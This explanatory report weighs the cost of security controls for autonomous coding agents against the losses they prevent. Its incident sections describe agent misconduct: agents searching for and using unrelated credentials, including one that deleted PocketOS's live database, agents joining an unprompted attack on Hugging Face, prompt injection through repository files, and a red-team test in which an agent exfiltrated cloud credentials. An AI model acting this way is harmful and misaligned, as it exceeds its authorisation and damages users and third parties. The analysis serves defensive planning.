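# How teams price security overhead against speed when deploying autonomous agents

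## What agents can damage, and how to price a control

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses which tools to use and acts on the results, with little step-by-step direction from a person. Software teams use agents to write and repair code, and some also let them change cloud servers and live databases. The access that makes an agent useful also lets it do damage, so teams add security controls such as permission requests, restricted environments and expiring credentials. These controls add overhead because developers wait for checks, harmless jobs fail, and somebody has to maintain the configuration. To price this overhead, a team measures it in the same units as the losses the controls prevent, then keeps the controls that prevent more loss than they add in overhead.

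### A working session

OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) uses the ordinary example of a developer asking a coding agent to fix a bug in a parser, the part of a program that interprets incoming text. The agent might read the source files, search for the faulty function, edit a file, and then run the tests with a shell command, a typed instruction the developer would otherwise enter by hand. If a test needed a missing library, the agent would download it. Once the fix was ready, the agent would call the service that hosts the team's code, using a credential (a key or token that the service accepts as proof of permission).

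These steps carry very different risks. Searching the code changes nothing, and version control lets the team reverse edits inside the project folder. Shell commands, network requests and changes outside the folder can do lasting harm. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has an automatic mode built on this distinction. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reads and in-project edits go ahead without a check, and a second model examines most of the rest. OpenAI cautions that an agent that has read customer records may disclose them in a later message, and nobody can reliably undo a disclosure.

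The damage a bad command can do depends largely on the agent's credentials. The most damage an agent could do with its access is usually called its blast radius. In OpenAI's example, the agent is allowed to open a draft pull request, which is a proposed change that someone else must accept, but not to merge the change into the product. The worst likely result is some wasted time and a bad proposal. If the same agent holds the developer's own cloud key, the worst result may include losing the production database, which customers depend on.

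### Four sources of harm

Anthropic sorts dangerous actions by four causes, and any of them could turn up while an agent is fixing that parser.

An overeager action is a harmful step that serves the user's goal but goes beyond what the user authorised. In one case from Anthropic's internal incident log, an agent hit an authentication error and, without asking anyone, began searching configuration files for other tokens it could use. Such actions are hard to catch because they look like sensible problem-solving.

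An agent makes an honest mistake when it misjudges what its action will affect. In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a customer's production database. Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the incident offline in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*. Their agent fixes a bug and runs the tests, as any developer would, but the tests recreate a table in a database they share with the live site. Current models wiped the live records in about half of the sessions. They wiped none in 15 sessions where the tests used a temporary database.

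Prompt injection uses instructions hidden in content the agent reads to divert it from the user's task. For example, a file in the repository might contain instructions to install an unapproved package and disable a security test, and an agent that opens the file while working may follow them.

A misaligned model pursues a goal of its own. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) analyses a simple version, in which an agent spends part of its owner's computing capacity on an unauthorised task. When Anthropic described its automatic mode, it wrote that it did not see this kind of misalignment in practice.

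Overeagerness and misalignment are hard to tell apart. In July 2026 OpenAI ran a security evaluation in which some agents had an impossible task. According to Wang and colleagues, these agents looked for a way to cheat and came across agents in other sandboxes, and about 700 agents eventually joined an attack on Hugging Face, a separate company. No attacker directed them. This could be called extreme overeagerness or misalignment, but the distinction may not matter much for choosing controls, since the remedy in either case is to block the action or put the target out of reach.

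Prompt injection accounts for little of the harm on record, although it dominates security research. Wang and colleagues catalogued 72 incidents with real-world harm, of which 62 had no attacker and only 2 were prompt injection. By contrast, prompt injection made up 76 of the 89 attacks that researchers had demonstrated on commercial products. The catalogue relies on public reports, so it may undercount attacks such as key theft, which a company notices later than a deleted database. But ordinary sessions also suggest that agents often cause problems without an attacker. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found 16,118 episodes in which a developer visibly objected to what an agent had done. The agent had misread the developer's intent in about 27% of them and gone beyond the stated scope in about 10%.

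### Lowering the chance of harm and capping the damage

Teams that run agents commonly use five controls. An approval prompt asks a person to allow an action before the agent takes it. Change approval requires another person to sign off before a change reaches a live system. A reviewer model is a second AI model that allows or blocks the agent's proposed actions. A sandbox uses the operating system or a virtual machine to limit which files and networks the agent can reach. A short-lived credential expires after seconds, minutes or hours, whereas a standing credential works until someone revokes it.

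Approval prompts, change approval and reviewer models lower the chance of harm. In each case, a person or model reviews the agent's proposed action before it runs, and the reviewer will sometimes be wrong. Sandboxes and short-lived credentials mainly limit the damage, because a sandbox keeps some targets out of the agent's reach and a leaked token soon stops working. Course slides from UT Austin's *Permissions and sandboxing* present this distinction as two settings that a user should choose separately: what the agent can touch and when it must ask.

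The two are easy to confuse because a written rule can appear to block more than it does. The same slides give the example of a Claude Code rule that forbids reading the folder where a developer keeps login keys. The rule stops the agent's file-reading tool but not a shell command that prints a file from that folder. To block that too, the developer needs a limit enforced by the operating system.

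A model's judgment can also fail when the harmful request comes from the user. *How we contain Claude across products* describes an internal Anthropic exercise from February 2026 in which a researcher tricked a colleague into pasting a prepared prompt into Claude Code. The prompt mixed routine setup steps with instructions to read the colleague's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. The agent did so in 24 of 25 attempts. Because the instructions came from the user, using a model to check the agent's actions against the user's wishes would have given no reason to block them. Anthropic concluded that only limits on outgoing traffic and on readable folders would have prevented the leak.

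### The formula

A single expression covers the controls that check actions, and a small change adapts it to those that cap damage. The net value of a control, per checked action, is

p·r·L − c − (1−p)·f·w

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| p | share of checked actions that are dangerous | 1 in 1,000 |
| r | recall, the share of dangerous actions the control stops | 80% |
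| L | average loss when a dangerous action goes through | $2,000 |
| c | cost of one check | $0.05 |
| f | false-stop rate, the share of harmless actions the control blocks | 1% |
| w | cost of one false stop | $2 |

Without the control, a team expects to lose p·L on each action. With it, the team expects to lose p·(1−r)·L to dangerous actions the control misses, pays c for the check, and pays w whenever the control blocks a harmless action. Subtracting the second total from the first gives the expression above.

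With the invented values in the table, the control prevents an expected $1.60 of loss per action (0.001 × 0.8 × $2,000). The check costs 5 cents and false stops add about 2 cents, so the expected net saving is about $1.53 per action.

That conclusion depends heavily on p. If only one action in 100,000 is dangerous, the prevented loss falls to 1.6 cents and the control loses about 5 cents each time it runs. Break-even is at about one dangerous action in 23,000. False stops can also make a control cost more than it saves. At the original p, if the control blocks one harmless action in ten and each block costs $20 of an engineer's time, false stops cost $2.00 per action. That exceeds the loss the control prevents, even if it still catches 80% of dangerous actions.

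A team can partly control several of these quantities. If the control skips file reads, as Claude Code's automatic mode does, the remaining actions are riskier on average, so p rises and each check is worth more. The cost w depends on what happens after a block. Anthropic returns the refusal to the agent with a reason, and the agent usually finds another route, so a false stop leads to one retry. If the same refusal ended an overnight job, w would be the loss of a night's work.

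For a control that caps damage, the reduction in L replaces r·L. Suppose a sandbox cuts the average loss in the example from $2,000 to $100. It prevents $1.90 in losses per action, before its own costs. But the check that was worth $1.53 is now worth only about one cent, because the loss it guards against is much smaller. A team therefore cannot simply add the values of two controls, and one that has contained its agent well may be able to drop a check it used to need.

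This arithmetic predates agents. In *Evaluation of Intrusion Detection Systems*, Ulvila and Gaffney (2003) calculated the expected cost of using programs that watch a network for break-ins. Their calculation used the share of sessions that are attacks, the detection and false-alarm rates, and the costs of missed attacks and false alarms. They assumed that a missed attack costs 500 times as much as a false alarm. For one detector, the policy with the lowest expected cost was to ignore every alarm when fewer than about 7 sessions in 100 million were attacks, and to treat every session as an attack when more than about 7 in 1,000 were. Using the detector's alarms to decide lowered the expected cost only between those two rates. *The More the Better?* (2026) reports a similar effect for AI models that review financial memos. When defects are rare, a missed defect has to cost far more before a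 team of reviewers beats a single reviewer.

Ulvila and Gaffney advised organisations to estimate costs from their own records, with industry surveys as a rough guide. In *Toward Cost-Sensitive Modeling for Intrusion Detection* (2000), Lee, Miller and colleagues similarly separated damage, the cost of responding and the cost of running the detector, and added a penalty for shutting out legitimate users. They warned that trying to express every factor in dollars and probabilities usually misleads, and preferred relative magnitudes. This is sensible advice for agents too, because a team that cannot put a dollar figure on L can often still say whether a bad action would cost ten times or ten thousand times as much as a false stop.

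The formula treats L as an average, which may hide a very uneven spread. Tang and colleagues judged that 90.5% of their episodes led to lost effort and trust but no irreversible damage. An average loss of $2,000 could mean 999 trivial incidents and one that costs $2 million, and a company that could not survive a $2 million loss should not plan around the average. The formula also assumes that a control is as likely to catch expensive mistakes as cheap ones. And it prices each action separately, although an agent may build on its earlier errors. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) sketches a model in which expected harm per unreviewed action rises with the share of actions that nobody reviews. Under that assumption, reviewing some actions can be worthwhile even when the basic harm from one action is lower than the cost of reviewing it. The model is conceptual, and its inputs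 are not estimated from data.

### The cost of not deploying

The formula compares an agent that has a control with the same agent without it. Teams often have to decide whether to use the agent at all, which also requires knowing how much more value the agent provides than the next-best way of doing the work.

Suppose that value is 50 cents per action and the other numbers stay as in the table. Without the control, the agent loses $1.50 per action, because the expected damage is $2.00. With the control, it earns about 3 cents, so it is barely worth using. A team that would otherwise have no agent gains only those 3 cents, not the $1.53 difference between running the agent with and without the control. Now suppose the work is worth $3.00 per action. The controlled agent earns about $2.53, and a security team that bans it gives up that amount on every action, though the loss won't appear in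 incident reports.

Anthropic makes this argument about its own staff. A year before writing, it would have refused to give its model enough access to take down an internal service. It now grants such access routinely because, it argues, not deploying agents means giving up more as they do more of the work. Anthropic sells the agent and has reason to favour adoption, but the loss it describes is real. OpenAI, also a seller, notes that controls that obstruct legitimate work can also push people towards tools that nobody governs.

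When potential losses from a breach are high, a sensible firm may deploy less of a more capable AI system, even after counting the productivity gains. *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (Choi, 2026) derives this from a model of a firm that weighs those gains against expected breach losses. The model separates spending that makes a breach less likely, such as monitoring, from access limits that reduce the loss when one occurs. It assumes that firms give more capable systems wider access because their controls lag behind. The effect disappears if the firm can grant capability without the extra access, or if it contains losses well enough. The result is theoretical and the numbers are illustrative, but it suggests that spending on limiting damage can also let a firm use the agent more.

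### Who pays for delay and who pays for damage

So far the analysis has added up costs and benefits regardless of whom they affect. In practice, the developer waits for the check and is held responsible for the late feature, while a deleted database harms the operations staff who restore it, the company and its customers.

In the example, suppose the developer bears the whole cost of checks and false stops but feels only 1% of the average loss, or $20. The control then saves the developer 1.6 cents per action but costs them 7 cents, a net loss of about 5 cents. The developer therefore has a rational motive to switch it off, even though it is worth $1.53 per action to the company.

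Anderson and Moore described this pattern in computer security in their 2006 paper *The Economics of Information Security*. They observed that systems are especially likely to fail when the people guarding them don't suffer from the failure. In their example of card fraud, American banks generally had to refund a disputed transaction unless they could show that the customer was cheating. British banks could usually insist that their cash machines were secure and that the customer was mistaken or lying. The British banks spent more on security but suffered more fraud, apparently because staff knew that complaints would go nowhere and became careless.

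The same split exists between companies. The Hugging Face attack began in one firm's evaluation and damaged another firm. Choi accounts for such spillovers by multiplying the firm's expected loss by (1+e), where e is the harm to outsiders for each dollar of harm to the firm. If e is 1, a company that counts only its own losses is using half the true value of L and will reject some controls that are worth having. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that competition makes this worse because firms collect the efficiency gains from unmonitored agents and leave much of the rare, severe risk to everyone else, unless liability makes them pay for it. Anderson and Moore cite the older legal principle that liability should rest with whoever can best manage the risk. Inside a company, that is often the team that sets the agent's permissions and seldom the developer waiting for a prompt to clear.

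## Estimating what an incident would cost

A team can time a security check or count its false stops within a week of turning it on. The formula's other two main inputs, L (the average loss when a dangerous action goes through) and p (the share of actions that are dangerous), take more work to estimate. Serious losses are rare, so many teams have none of their own to measure. They can still estimate L from its parts and p from events that are far more common.

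### The parts of a loss

Verizon's *2026 Breach Impact Study* (2026) analyses about 70,000 insurance claims for cyber incidents in the United States. It divides losses into money taken by criminals, business interruption, response and recovery, and liability to outsiders. An agent that wipes a database demands no ransom, so a team pricing agent incidents needs a slightly different list:

- Downtime: refunds, penalties and idle staff while the service is down. Business interruption appeared in about 10% of Verizon's claims but made up about 22% of the cost.
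- Recovery work: the hours that staff and consultants spend finding the cause and restoring the system. Response and recovery costs turned up in almost 70% of claims, usually for modest sums. The median bill for incident response was about $25,000.
- Lost sales: customers who leave and prospects who never sign. SecureWorld's *2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026), an article on IBM's annual survey, puts lost business, detection and escalation together at about 63% of the cost of a breach.
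- Lost data: the cost of re-creating records, or of doing without them.
- Legal exposure: lawyers, fines and settlements. Liability appeared in only 6.4% of Verizon's claims, with a median of about $22,000, but extreme cases passed $4.1 million and lawsuits can arrive years after the event.
- Harm to customers and other outsiders that the team does not pay for.

A lawsuit can turn harm to outsiders into a cost for the team. PYMNTS's *OpenAI's Agents Broke Out, and California Sent the Bill* (2026) describes a suit by California's attorney general against OpenAI over the agents that allegedly attacked Hugging Face. Without such a suit, the hacked company pays for its own cleanup. If cases like this succeed, firms that run agents will have to include more of the damage to others in their own L.

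### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS sells software that car-rental firms use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. On Friday 24 April 2026 a coding agent deleted its live database. The fullest account comes from the company's founder, Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, which he posted the next day. He gives these steps:

1. The agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in staging, a practice copy of the live system.
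2. It ran into a credential mismatch. Without asking anyone, it set out to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud host.
3. It looked for a token that would let it do so and found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to manage web domains and says he did not know it could delete volumes.
4. It sent Railway a single deletion request, which went through without any confirmation. The volume held the live database and its backups, and all of it was gone in nine seconds.
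5. Crane alerted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes. More than 30 hours later, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the data.

Meanwhile, PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup. On Saturday morning, renters arrived to collect cars, and the rental firms had no record of the renters. Crane spent the day helping his customers rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

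Railway confirmed the central facts in its own account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The agent had found a long-lived token on the user's machine and used it to delete a production volume. Railway's dashboard gave users 48 hours to undo a deletion, but its API, the interface that programs use, deleted volumes immediately.

The two accounts differ on permissions and backups. Crane wrote that every Railway token had full powers. Abdelwahab replied that narrower tokens existed, but conceded that the creation process steered users towards a broad one. Crane believed that the recent backups were deleted with the volume. Abdelwahab wrote that Railway also kept disaster backups at another site, and that the deletion had only made the customer's backups look unavailable. On 27 April Crane announced that Railway had recovered the data. Tom's Hardware's *Victim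 of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) reproduces the post.

The agent's motive and the length of the outage are both uncertain. Crane's account of the motive comes largely from a written "confession" that he asked the agent for afterwards, and MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Claude-Powered AI Agent Deletes Production Database in 9 Seconds* points out that such self-reports can be incomplete or misleading. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, an entry in a public incident monitor with an AI-generated summary, gives the length of the outage as 30 hours. In Crane's post, however, 30 hours is the time since the deletion, and by then his customers were already working again with old data. The complete stoppage was therefore probably shorter than 30 hours, while the period with missing records lasted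 about three days.

### Putting a price on it

Neither Crane nor Railway published a cost. The table estimates what the same event would cost a hypothetical company in PocketOS's position, and every quantity in it is an assumption. The company has 100 customers, each paying $400 a month and worth $4,000 a year in profit. Technical staff cost $100 an hour and clerical staff $30.

| Part of the loss | Data returns after three days | Data never returns |
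|---|---|---|
| Downtime | Credit of a quarter of a month's fees: $10,000 | Credit of a full month's fees: $40,000 |
| Recovery work | 3 people for 30 hours each: $9,000 | 3 people for 120 hours each: $36,000 |
| Lost sales | 5 customers leave: $20,000 | 25 customers leave: $100,000 |
| Lost data | 600 bookings re-entered at 10 minutes each: $3,000 | 6,000 bookings re-entered: $30,000 |
| Legal exposure | Initial advice: $4,000 | Advice and settlements: $50,000 |
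| **Cost to the company** | **$46,000** | **$256,000** |
| Harm to customers | $500 each in extra work and lost rentals: $50,000 | $2,000 each: $200,000 |
| **Total** | **$96,000** | **$456,000** |

With these assumptions the customers bear roughly half of the damage.

The largest uncertainty is whether the data can be recovered. PocketOS was fortunate to recover its data. Eleven days earlier, another Railway customer had lost a volume, and an employee said in the support thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026) that deletion through the API was immediate and permanent. In another thread, *Undo Agent wiped my production database in error*, denseflux reported that an agent had overwritten a production database that had no backup. According to an automated reply, Railway did not restore data in such cases.

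If the chance of recovery is four in five, the expected loss is $168,000 (0.8 × $96,000 + 0.2 × $456,000). If the chance is one in two, it is $276,000. A working undo would have changed the result far more than either adjustment, because Crane noticed the deletion within minutes and could have reversed it for perhaps a few hundred dollars of staff time. Railway has since extended the 48-hour window to deletions made through its API.

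The $168,000 is the cost of one very bad action, whereas L is the average cost across all dangerous actions. Suppose one dangerous action in 100 deletes a database at that cost and the other 99 each cost $100 to repair. L is then about $1,780, and the deletion accounts for 94% of it. A team should therefore put most of its effort into estimating what share of bad actions would be severe and whether it could reverse them, because refining the cost of an ordinary mistake changes L very little.

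### Surveys and insurance claims

Published averages can help check such an estimate, but they vary widely. IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2026* (2026) puts the average breach at $4.99 million, up 12% in a year and the survey's highest figure yet. The insurer Coalition reported an average claim of $116,000 for 2025, according to Risk & Insurance's *Cyber Claims Frequency Rises but Severity Falls as Businesses Improve Defensive Posture* (2026). At Chubb, another insurer, the average claim from US companies with at least $1 billion in revenue doubled to about $4.4 million (Insurance Journal, 2026).

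| Source | Losses covered | Typical loss | Largest losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Breaches at 602 organisations, March 2025 to February 2026 | Average $4.99 million | Not comparable |
| Verizon, all firms | US insurance claims, January 2019 to October 2025 | Median $83,000 | Top 2.5% above $5 million |
| Verizon, revenue under $25 million | Same period | Median $38,000 | Top 2.5% above about $1 million |
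| Coalition, revenue under $25 million | Claims in 2025 | Average $77,000 | Not comparable |
| Chubb, revenue of $1 billion or more | US claims in 2025 | Average $4.4 million | Not comparable |

IBM's average is about 65 times Coalition's figure for small firms because the two measure different things. IBM's survey covers breaches of customer and company records and includes an estimate of lost business. Coalition's figure covers every kind of cyber claim, and the most common kind, a compromised email account, cost $27,000 on average. A small software company that used IBM's $4.99 million average in the formula would justify almost any control.

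Cost estimates also depend on how researchers choose their cases. IBM and the Ponemon Institute's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* (2025) states that its researchers recruited organisations instead of sampling at random, so margins of error do not apply. They believed their sample leaned towards organisations with mature security programmes, and they did not test whether firms that declined to take part had different costs. They also extrapolated costs instead of taking them from accounts, and no breach in that year's study involved more than 113,000 records. Emerging Europe's *Policy without control* (2026) found much the same limits in the 2026 edition and noted that IBM sells the kinds of products the findings favour.

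Insurance claims show what insurers paid or set aside, but they leave out people without insurance, uninsured losses and damage to reputation. Verizon therefore calls its figures a floor. *Cyber Losses Run Up To 140 Times The Top Insurance Claims* (Hinton, 2026) describes how the risk-modelling company Cyberwrite tried to measure the gap. It compared 26 documented incidents with Verizon's claims and found losses up to 140 times the benchmark for the largest claims. Cyberwrite has a commercial interest in the result because it sells loss estimates to insurers, and 26 major attacks are a poor guide to what an ordinary incident would cost.

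A few huge losses dominate all of these datasets. The law firm MLT Aikins reports that claims in an earlier study by the risk firm NetDiligence ranged from under $1,000 to over $500 million, and that companies with at least $2 billion in revenue made 2% of the claims but accounted for 51% of the cost. In NetDiligence's *Annual Cyber Claims Study* (2025), 24% of claims from large companies reached $5 million, compared with 0.7% of claims from smaller firms.

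Verizon prefers medians for this reason, and a median describes a typical incident better, but expected loss requires the mean. Verizon's top 2.5% of claims each exceeded $5 million, so they alone add at least $125,000 to the mean (0.025 × $5 million), already more than the $83,000 median. Verizon declined to publish the mean but said it would be seven figures, so a team that used the median for L would understate its expected loss by a factor of at least 12.

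The data also include very little about agents. Verizon has separate categories for ransomware, email fraud, and supply-chain and third-party incidents, but not for deletions by a company's own agent. The AI incidents that IBM priced are mostly attacks, such as prompt injection at $5.89 million, or badly configured cloud systems. The $5.89 million figure is the average for incidents in breached organisations, so it can't be used to estimate the cost of an injection that a sandbox contained.

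Public incident databases record agent failures but rarely help estimate their cost. The OECD entry on PocketOS gives no dollar figure. The AI Incident Database reprints Cyber Security News' *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026), which gives the wrong date for the deletion and was published before the data was recovered. A reader who relied on it would estimate the cost of a permanent loss. Teams also can't calculate an incident rate from these databases, because nobody knows how many agent sessions ended without an incident.

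### Estimating frequency from a team's own records

Insurers can publish claim rates because they know how many policyholders they have. Coalition's customers with revenue under $25 million filed about 1.2 claims per 100 firms in 2025. At $77,000 per claim, that comes to about $930 per firm per year. But email fraud and fraudulent transfers made up 58% of claims across all of Coalition's customers, so this figure mostly reflects risks that a company faces whether or not it uses agents.

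A team's best evidence about agent incidents is its own logs, and blocked actions are the easiest place to start. Suppose a control checks 40,000 actions in a month and blocks 40, and an engineer who reviews those 40 judges 8 to be dangerous. If the control's recall is 80%, it probably missed another 2, so there were about 10 dangerous actions and p is about 1 in 4,000. The recall figure is the weak point, but the team can test it by sampling actions that the control allowed. The engineer must also use the same definition of "dangerous" for p and L. Counting every suspicious command in p while setting L to the cost of a deleted database would inflate the expected loss many times over.

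Near misses give information about disasters that have not happened yet. The PocketOS deletion needed several things to go wrong in succession, and most of them leave traces even when nothing breaks. A team could estimate each step separately. The numbers here are invented:

| Step | Evidence | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| An agent session hits a credential error | Session logs | 200 in 10,000 sessions a month |
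| The agent searches for another credential | Session logs | 10 of those 200 |
| It finds one that can delete live data | Scan of files the agent can read | 1 search in 10 |
| It uses that credential to delete something | Rehearsal with a dummy token | At most 1 time in 20 |

Multiplying these rates gives at most 0.05 deletions a month, or 0.6 a year. At $168,000 each, the expected loss is up to about $100,000 a year, or 84 cents per session. The cheapest way to reduce this loss is to remove powerful tokens that the team's agents can read. Removing nine-tenths of them cuts the expected loss by nine-tenths.

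A team can multiply these rates only if it measures each one among the cases that reached that step. The last rate is the hardest to measure because nobody wants to observe it in production. Instead, a team can set up a harmless copy of the system, leave a dummy token where the agent will find it, and run the task many times. Wang and colleagues ran this kind of test when they replayed the Replit deletion, and they found a very high rate.

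Other companies' incidents are also useful as near misses. A Railway customer who read the support thread of 13 April would have learned that the API offered no undo, eleven days before the PocketOS deletion. The thread takes a few minutes to read, and that information changes the estimate of L more than that of p.

### When nothing has gone wrong yet

The "at most 1 time in 20" in the table comes from 60 invented rehearsals with no deletions. Seeing no deletions limits how high the true rate can plausibly be, though it doesn't prove the rate is zero. If each trial independently has probability p of causing harm, the chance of no harm in n trials is (1−p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After n trials without harm, one can be 95% confident that the true rate is no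 higher than 3/n.

So if a team sees no dangerous actions in 3,000, the ceiling on their rate is 1 in 1,000, and if it sees none in 30,000, the ceiling is 1 in 10,000. The five-cent check in the earlier example breaks even at about one dangerous action in 23,000, so the team would need about 69,000 actions without a dangerous one to be 95% confident that it can drop the check. If the team has seen one dangerous action, the 3 becomes 4.7, and if it has seen two, 6.3.

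The rule is much less reassuring about rare disasters. Suppose agents have taken a million actions without deleting a database. The ceiling on the deletion rate is then 3 in a million, which at $168,000 per deletion still allows an expected loss of about 50 cents per action. Over the next million actions, that could add up to $504,000, the cost of three deletions. More data doesn't remove the problem, because a clean record of any length still allows an average of three incidents over the next stretch of the same length. If three incidents would ruin a company, it has to limit the damage in advance rather than wait for a longer record.

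The ceiling also depends on conditions staying the same. A new model, a token with broader permissions or a different kind of task can change the incident rate, which makes earlier trials weaker evidence. Counting sessions is safer than counting actions, since actions within a session are rarely independent. An agent that misunderstands its task, for example, may repeat the same mistake 20 times. A record may also look clean because nobody noticed the harm.

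### The rise in attacks in autumn 2026

Most of the cost data predates autumn 2026, when attacks that used AI agents rose sharply. Verizon's claims data ends in October 2025 and IBM's breach data in February 2026. Organisations in IBM's survey had already reported a 56% increase in AI-driven attacks. One of the autumn attacks hit Railway, the host that PocketOS used.

*Incident Report* (Cooper, Saraceno and colleagues, 2026) describes the incident from Railway's side. On 20 October an attacker exploited an unknown flaw in the system that builds customers' software and took an internal credential. An alert reached the engineer on call six and a half hours later. By then the attacker was in a position to copy Railway's source code, which helped them send out groups of agents to look for further weaknesses. Railway's engineers worked in shifts through the night, closing routes while the attacker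 tried others in parallel. The attacker decrypted secrets from at most 1.85% of customer workspaces, or about 100,000.

Railway believes the attacker wanted to resell keys to AI services. Stolen keys led to about $740,000 of unauthorised AI use, according to TechRadar's *Cloud hosting firm Railway says recent breach leads to $740,000 in fraudulent*. The bills fell on the customers whose keys the thieves used, though the average across 100,000 workspaces was about $7. In response, Railway stopped all builds twice and logged every user out, which also affected customers who had lost nothing.

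A team should therefore treat an attack rate from 2025 as a low estimate for late 2026. It needs to raise only the part of p that comes from attackers, because more attacks do not make an agent more likely to misread a task. The team can split p into the probability of harm from attackers and the probability of harm from the agent's own errors, then calculate how far the first would have to rise to change the decision. Suppose p is 1 in 50,000, so that the five-cent check does not pay for itself. If attackers cause half of the dangerous actions, the check becomes worthwhile once attacks rise a little more than threefold. If attackers cause only about a seventh, their share of the harmful incidents that Wang and colleagues catalogued, attacks would have to rise more than ninefold.

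## Asking people to approve actions and changes

The check in the earlier examples cost five cents, which pays for less than two seconds of an engineer's time at $100 an hour. Approval prompts and change approval both take people's time, so they need separate cost estimates.

### What one prompt costs

The visible cost of an approval prompt is the click. A developer reads a line or two and chooses to allow or deny the action. If the developer has moved on to other work, they also have to recall what the agent was doing, decide, and then find their place again. Meanwhile the agent stands idle, and this wait often costs more than the developer's time. The cost of one prompt is

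h·(t + s) + v·d

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| h | hourly cost of the person | $100 |
| t | time to read the prompt and click | 5 seconds |
| s | time lost in switching attention | 2 minutes |
| v | cost of getting the agent's work one hour later | $20 |
| d | wait until someone answers | 15 minutes |

With these invented values, the click costs 14 cents, the switch $3.33 and the wait $5.00, for a total of $8.47. A team can measure d by recording when each prompt appears and when someone answers it.

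The value of v depends on who needs the result and how soon. The agent's running cost matters little, because an idle agent uses almost no computing power. If a release is waiting for the fix, v may be hundreds of dollars, but it is close to zero if nobody will look at the work until Monday. A developer can avoid the wait by watching the agent and answering at once, but the team then pays $100 an hour for that developer's time.

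Short waits add up when prompts are frequent. If an agent raises k prompts per hour of work and waits d hours for each answer, it works for only 1/(1 + k·d) of the total time. With six prompts per hour of work and a 15-minute wait for each, the agent works 40% of the time, so an hour's work takes two and a half hours.

### An overnight run

At night the wait lasts until morning. Suppose a developer starts a job at 7 p.m. that needs eight hours of agent work, and returns at 8 a.m. If prompts arrive at random, at an average of k per hour of work, the agent can expect to complete

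(1 − e^(−kT)) / k

hours before the first prompt stops it, where T is the length of the job. With six prompts an hour, that comes to ten minutes. The agent then sits idle for almost 13 hours.

The remaining 7 hours and 50 minutes of work are done during the day and, with a 15-minute wait at each prompt, take about 19.6 working hours. Without prompts, the result would have been ready when the developer arrived. At $20 an hour, the delay costs about $390. The 48 clicks cost less than $7 in total, and switching attention costs about $160.

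Halving the number of prompts barely helps an overnight run, because the agent then stops after 20 minutes instead of 10. To have a 90% chance of running all night without stopping, the agent could raise only about one prompt per 76 hours of work. An overnight run therefore needs a different kind of control, or an agent that can set aside the blocked step and work on something else.

Nuro, a self-driving technology company, took the first route. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Nuro's research agents work overnight in auto mode, where a reviewer model replaces most approval prompts, and engineers review the finished pull requests in the morning. A run can still stall, because Claude Code goes back to asking for approval after the reviewer model blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session.

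Anthropic also reports that users of auto mode on its business plans ship about 25% more pull requests than people who don't use it. People chose whether to use the mode, so some of the gap may come from existing differences between the two groups. The figure also doesn't measure the value of the pull requests.

### How often people catch a dangerous command

A permission prompt that costs $8.47 could still be worth the money if people caught most dangerous actions. In 2026, Anthropic tested whether they do, using 1,053 professional testers hired through a research vendor for what they understood to be a coding study. The testers worked in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved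 it. Approval never ran anything harmful, because only the displayed text was different. Anthropic then gave the same commands to its reviewer model.

The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), and the reviewer model stopped 937 (89%). The model stopped 800 commands that the testers had approved, and the testers stopped 6 that the model allowed. The other figures in this table follow by subtraction.

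| | Model blocked | Model allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Person blocked** | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| **Person approved** | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| **Total** | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The table suggests that having a person review whatever the model lets through adds little. The two checks together caught 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for the model alone. Of the 116 commands that the model missed, the testers stopped 6, or about 5%. They would have stopped about 16 if their mistakes were unrelated to the model's.

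People also stopped fewer dangerous commands as sessions went on, falling from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the model's rate stayed flat. Fatigue is a natural explanation, but testers who click quickly get through more prompts, so the late group may also have contained more people who were careless from the start. Anthropic does not say that it randomised when the command appeared.

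### Does the result carry over to real work?

The testers had nothing of their own to lose. A developer has a much stronger reason to read a command that would erase their own project, and knows the code well enough to see what the command would destroy. Paid testers may also have wanted to finish quickly. But they knew they were being evaluated, which usually makes people more careful, and the planted command was meant to be obvious. Many real accidents are harder to spot, such as an agent searching for other credentials after a login error.

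Anthropic also had an interest in the outcome. It sells the reviewer model, designed the comparison, and published the result in the announcement that made auto mode the default. The vendor recorded the testers' choices, but Anthropic has not published the list of commands, and a list that resembled the reviewer model's rules would favour the model. The study measures recall but does not report how often either side blocked harmless commands, so the burden of false stops is unknown.

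These objections could change the numbers a great deal and still leave the model ahead. To match its 89%, developers working in their own code would have to catch dangerous commands at about six and a half times the testers' rate of 13.6%. At three times that rate, they would still miss about 60% of them. Chance alone would move the testers' rate by only about two percentage points either way.

Some evidence from people's own projects points in the same direction. Anthropic had a model grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to share data. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a production database, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker than an experiment because users chose their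 own mode, perhaps according to the task, and the rates apply only to flagged sessions.

### What approval rates can and cannot show

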